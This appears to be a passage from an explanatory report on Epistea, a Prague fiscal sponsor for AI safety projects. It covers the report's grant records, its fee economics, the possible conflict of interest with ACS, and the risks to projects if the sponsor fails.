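A fiscal sponsor must sometimes refuse an expense or tell a donor that something has gone wrong. Epistea's staff may find that awkward when the person asking for the money co-founded their organization. They also have a financial reason to keep a large client happy, because Epistea said in 2023 that it had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and overhead fees. ACS might find it hard to leave a sponsor that served it badly.

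The school's syllabus raises a milder question of independence. Gradual disempowerment and the alignment of complex systems are ACS's own subjects, so they are on the syllabus mostly because they interest the organizers, and their inclusion isn't evidence that the wider field considers them central. This is normal for a summer school, and the outside speakers provide some balance.

Epistea did separate the roles to some extent. Irena Kotíková ran it in 2023, and Kulveit was not on the staff list. Epistea has not said publicly whether Kulveit sits on its board or has a vote as a member of the association, who approves ACS's spending, or what happens when Epistea and ACS disagree. No conflict-of-interest policy has turned up either. There is no sign that anyone misused money. The funder's record lists ACS and Epistea together, so the fund knew who would receive the grant. Epistea could answer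 most of these questions by naming its board members and explaining publicly how it approves payments for ACS.

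## Fiscal sponsorship and Epistea's funding

Most of the money donors give to Epistea is for other projects that use it as their fiscal sponsor. From 2022 to 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $4.77 million in grants payable to Epistea, z.s. or to a recipient called Epistea US. Only $189,000 of that, or 4 percent, was for Epistea itself. The rest was for sponsored projects, including ACS, which accounted for 59 percent of the total.

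### How fiscal sponsorship works

A small group of researchers with a willing donor may still have no legal way to receive a grant. *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the website of Ashgro, another fiscal sponsor in the field, explains that some grantmakers pay only US public charities and that founding a charity is slow and expensive. The researchers can instead sign an agreement with an existing non-profit. The donor then chooses the project and pays the non-profit, which keeps a fee and holds the rest for the project.

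Besides forwarding the money, a sponsor provides contracts, enables the project to pay salaries and expenses, files returns, and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose, according to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, a post by Convergence Analysis, a US non-profit that hosts several outside teams. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide to setting up new projects, quotes a National Network of Fiscal Sponsors definition that also includes both administrative services and oversight. Both sources describe American practice, and Czech law may divide the duties somewhat differently.

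A sponsored project is usually not a legal entity. According to Open Collective, a platform for managing shared money, it uses the sponsor's legal entity and bank account. If a project leader spends grant money on a holiday, the sponsor has to explain this to the donor and possibly to the tax office. The sponsor therefore needs the right to refuse a payment, even when the person requesting it raised the money.

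Epistea has not published its fee. For comparison, *Announcing SparkWell* describes a sponsor whose 7 percent fee also covers monthly check-ins and some advice. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $74,000 for Simplex, a research group that studies the inner workings of neural networks, with Epistea as its sponsor. At SparkWell's rate, Epistea would have kept $5,180, leaving Simplex $68,820 to spend. That would be a good deal for a small group, since $5,180 would pay for only a short period of an accountant's work.

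A percentage fee becomes a worse deal as a project grows. A $2 million grant doesn't take 27 times as much bookkeeping as a $74,000 one, but at 7 percent the fee would be $140,000, enough to hire someone to run the finances. A successful project therefore has a reason to set up its own charity.

### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, and a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants, which donors then pay. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only donor behind Epistea's entries until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him for the two largest.

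| Year | Recommended for | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ACS | $425,000 | | |
| 2023 | Epistea itself | $189,000 | | |
| 2023 | PIBBSS | $186,000 | | |
| 2023 | ACS | $58,000 | | |
| 2024 | AI Futures Project | $505,000 | | |
| 2024 | Sentinel | $131,000 | | |
| 2024 | Simplex | $74,000 | | |
| 2024 | ACS | $64,000 | | |
| 2025 | ACS | $400,000 | | $306,000 |
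| 2025 | Live Theory | $58,000 | | $70,000 |
| 2025 | Amplifying AI Safety | $30,000 | | |
| 2026 | ACS (payable to Epistea US) | $730,000 | $622,000 | $228,000 |
| 2026 | Simplex | $250,000 | $397,000 | |
| 2026 | Research led by Petr Salaba | $26,000 | | |
| 2026 | Groundless Alignment | $16,000 | | |
| | **Total** | **$3,142,000** | **$1,019,000** | **$604,000** |

The last column is less certain than the others because it includes matching pledges, which donors pay only if the organization raises money elsewhere. For example, the $706,000 for ACS in 2025 consisted of $400,000 and a matching pledge of up to $306,000. It is unknown whether ACS raised the outside money. Without the pledges, the total falls from $4.77 million to $4.16 million.

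Even the firm amounts are recommendations, taken from the fund's own list. They are good evidence of what the assessors decided, but they do not show how much Epistea received or when. This matters most for 2026, because the fund still describes that round's $63.64 million as money it expects donors to distribute.

The list also covers only part of the projects' funding. The $64,000 listed for ACS in 2024 was less than the lowest salary in its job advertisement the following year. Unless ACS was spending savings or had almost no paid staff, it had other funders.

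Epistea has few clients, but two of them, ACS and Simplex, are large. In the 2026 round, Epistea and Epistea US were the recipients for four entries worth $2.27 million in total, and ACS and Simplex accounted for 98 percent of that. Ashgro was the recipient for six entries worth about $0.72 million in total, including pledges.

### Grants from other funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, listed a $200,000 grant in 2025 under the title "Epistea — AI Safety Conference" and later raised the amount to $326,630. The title doesn't give the conference's name or location, but the money was for that year's ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley, California, from 25 to 29 August. The conference's website, copied on Longterm Wiki, describes a meeting of more than 100 people on the mathematics of alignment, where participants could propose and lead their own sessions.

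The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, gave $160,000 for the Human-aligned AI Summer School in 2024 and $115,000 in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an automated check of the second grant against the fund's data, lists Epistea, z.s. as the grantee. The two grants are the clearest evidence of what Epistea does for the school. The first comes to about $1,230 per planned participant and the second to about $960, though the school may have had other income.

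Together, these grants add about $602,000 to the amounts in the table, for a total of roughly $5.4 million. That is a minimum, because Epistea may have received grants that no public list connects with its name.

The three funders share donors, so they provide less security than three independent ones would. Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Tallinn has given to the Long-Term Future Fund through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most recently $692,000 in a 2023 recommendation, so some of the money for the summer school may also have been Tallinn's. If both donors lost their fortunes or their interest in this kind of work, most of Epistea's known clients would be in trouble at the same time. Epistea faced a smaller version of this problem when the FTX Foundation collapsed in 2022.

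### Can Epistea live on fees?

In May 2023 Epistea called its reliance on project grants and overhead fees "not ideal" and asked for a long-term funder.

The grant lists support this account. Before the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended only one grant through Epistea, for ACS. It then recommended $189,000 for Epistea's general support. This was useful, but it was not the long-term funding the team wanted. It was about as much as Fixed Point could earn from its desks in four months if every member paid full price. No later grant for Epistea's own use has turned up, so the 2023 description may still be accurate.

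Fees alone could hardly have paid Epistea's four full-time employees. The fund's other two recommendations through Epistea in 2023, for ACS and PIBBSS, totaled $244,000. A 7 percent fee on that would be about $17,000, and twice that rate would bring in about $34,000. To earn $189,000 at 7 percent, Epistea would have had to handle $2.7 million, more than the fund recommended for all of Epistea's sponsored projects from 2022 to 2025.

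Much of the difference probably came from project funding. A grant for a summer school or a conference can include wages for the people who book the rooms and arrange the visas, and Epistea sells that kind of help. Epistea may therefore have received some of the money for other people's projects as payment for work, in addition to any fee. The funders' lists don't show how much, so Epistea's income from its clients could be several times what the fee alone would bring in.

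Charging a percentage of each grant can make small projects unprofitable for a sponsor. At 7 percent, a sponsor would earn $1,820 from the 2026 recommendation for Petr Salaba's research and $1,120 from the one for Groundless Alignment. Each project still needs an agreement, accounts and someone to check the receipts, which could easily cost more than that. If Epistea charges a similar rate, its large clients are in effect subsidizing its small ones. This subsidy may be one of the more valuable things Epistea provides, because a person offered $16,000 for a project has few other ways to receive it.

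The arrangement also makes the large clients hard to replace. At the same rate, the firm 2026 recommendations would bring in about $143,000 in fees, including $95,000 from ACS.

### Projects that moved on

Three of the projects that once received money through Epistea now appear to have legal entities of their own.

PIBBSS received its 2023 recommendation through Epistea. By 2025 it had a charity, Principles of Intelligence, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund named as the recipient of $20,000 and a matching pledge of up to $994,000. In 2024, Epistea was the recipient of $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2025 the group was to receive $1,535,000 directly, plus a pledge of $500,000. Sentinel, another forecasting group, also used Epistea in 2024. In 2025, Sentinel Research was the recipient of a grant for a different project,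 Epistemic Garden. Sentinel Research is probably the same group as Sentinel, though the fund's list doesn't confirm it.

None of them has explained publicly why it left, and there is no sign of a quarrel. The size of the fee is a plausible reason for at least one. At 7 percent, the AI Futures Project would have owed a sponsor about $107,000 on its firm 2025 recommendation, compared with $35,000 the year before. It could also have wanted more control over its contracts, or a donor might have preferred to pay it directly.

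This is how sponsorship ought to work for the projects. A new group can start immediately, find out whether anyone will fund it for a second year, and only then found a charity. Principles of Intelligence has become a sponsor itself. In 2026 it received funding recommendations for *The Alignment Journal* and for Iliad, which shares its name with the conference whose 2025 grant went to Epistea.

Sponsoring promising projects has a drawback for Epistea, because a sponsor tends to lose such projects just as their fees become substantial and then has to find new ones, which start small. Simplex is the exception so far, since it still used the Czech association after its recommendations grew from $74,000 in 2024 to $647,000 in 2026.

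### Epistea US

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Epistea US as the recipient of its entire recommendation for ACS, including the matching pledge. Every earlier recommendation for ACS had gone to Epistea, z.s., the Prague association. No other information about Epistea US was found, so it is unclear who controls it, whether it has US charitable status, and whether it shares staff or money with Epistea, z.s.

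Moskovitz can't have a general rule of paying only US charities, because the same round recommended $397,000 of his money for Simplex, payable to Epistea, z.s. ACS may instead have needed an American employer for its jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area. A US entity could also make Epistea more attractive to donors who insist on a US charity.

The change affects the Czech association's finances if Epistea US now keeps the fee for ACS. In that case, the association's part of the 2026 round is $689,000, and a 7 percent fee on that would be about $48,000. If the two organizations share their income, little has changed except which one holds the bank account.

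### What would happen if a sponsor failed

A project that keeps its money in its sponsor's bank account is exposed to the sponsor's financial losses. In 2024, the AI Futures Project, Sentinel, Simplex and ACS were recommended a total of $774,000 in grants through Epistea. If Epistea had run out of money late that year because of a loss on the house or a season, whatever remained of those grants would have been in its accounts, even though the four projects had nothing to do with the loss. Creditors might have claimed some of the money, and the outcome would have depended on the agreements and on Czech insolvency law. Even if the projects had eventually recovered everything, they might have been unable to pay anyone for months.

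A sponsor can also fail its projects while it is still solvent. If the one person who understands the accounts leaves, salaries and donor reports may be late. Epistea lost most of its original staff after the pandemic, so this is a realistic worry for an organization of its size. Delays would hurt a conference most, because it has a fixed date and has to pay deposits in advance, while a research group can usually cope with a month of delays.

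Projects can protect themselves to some extent by asking the sponsor to keep their money in a separate account, agreeing beforehand which charity would take over, and having donors pay in instalments so that less is at risk at any time. They can also move, as PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project did, though redirecting future grants is much easier than recovering money the sponsor already holds. Having two legal entities may also limit the damage, provided that Epistea US and the association don't owe each other money. It is unknown which of these protections Epistea's clients have.

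Searches have turned up no filed accounts for Epistea, although the Czech register of associations is part of the country's public register, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Without accounts, an outsider can't tell how much of its clients' money Epistea holds, what it charges them, or how long it could keep paying its own staff if the grants stopped.
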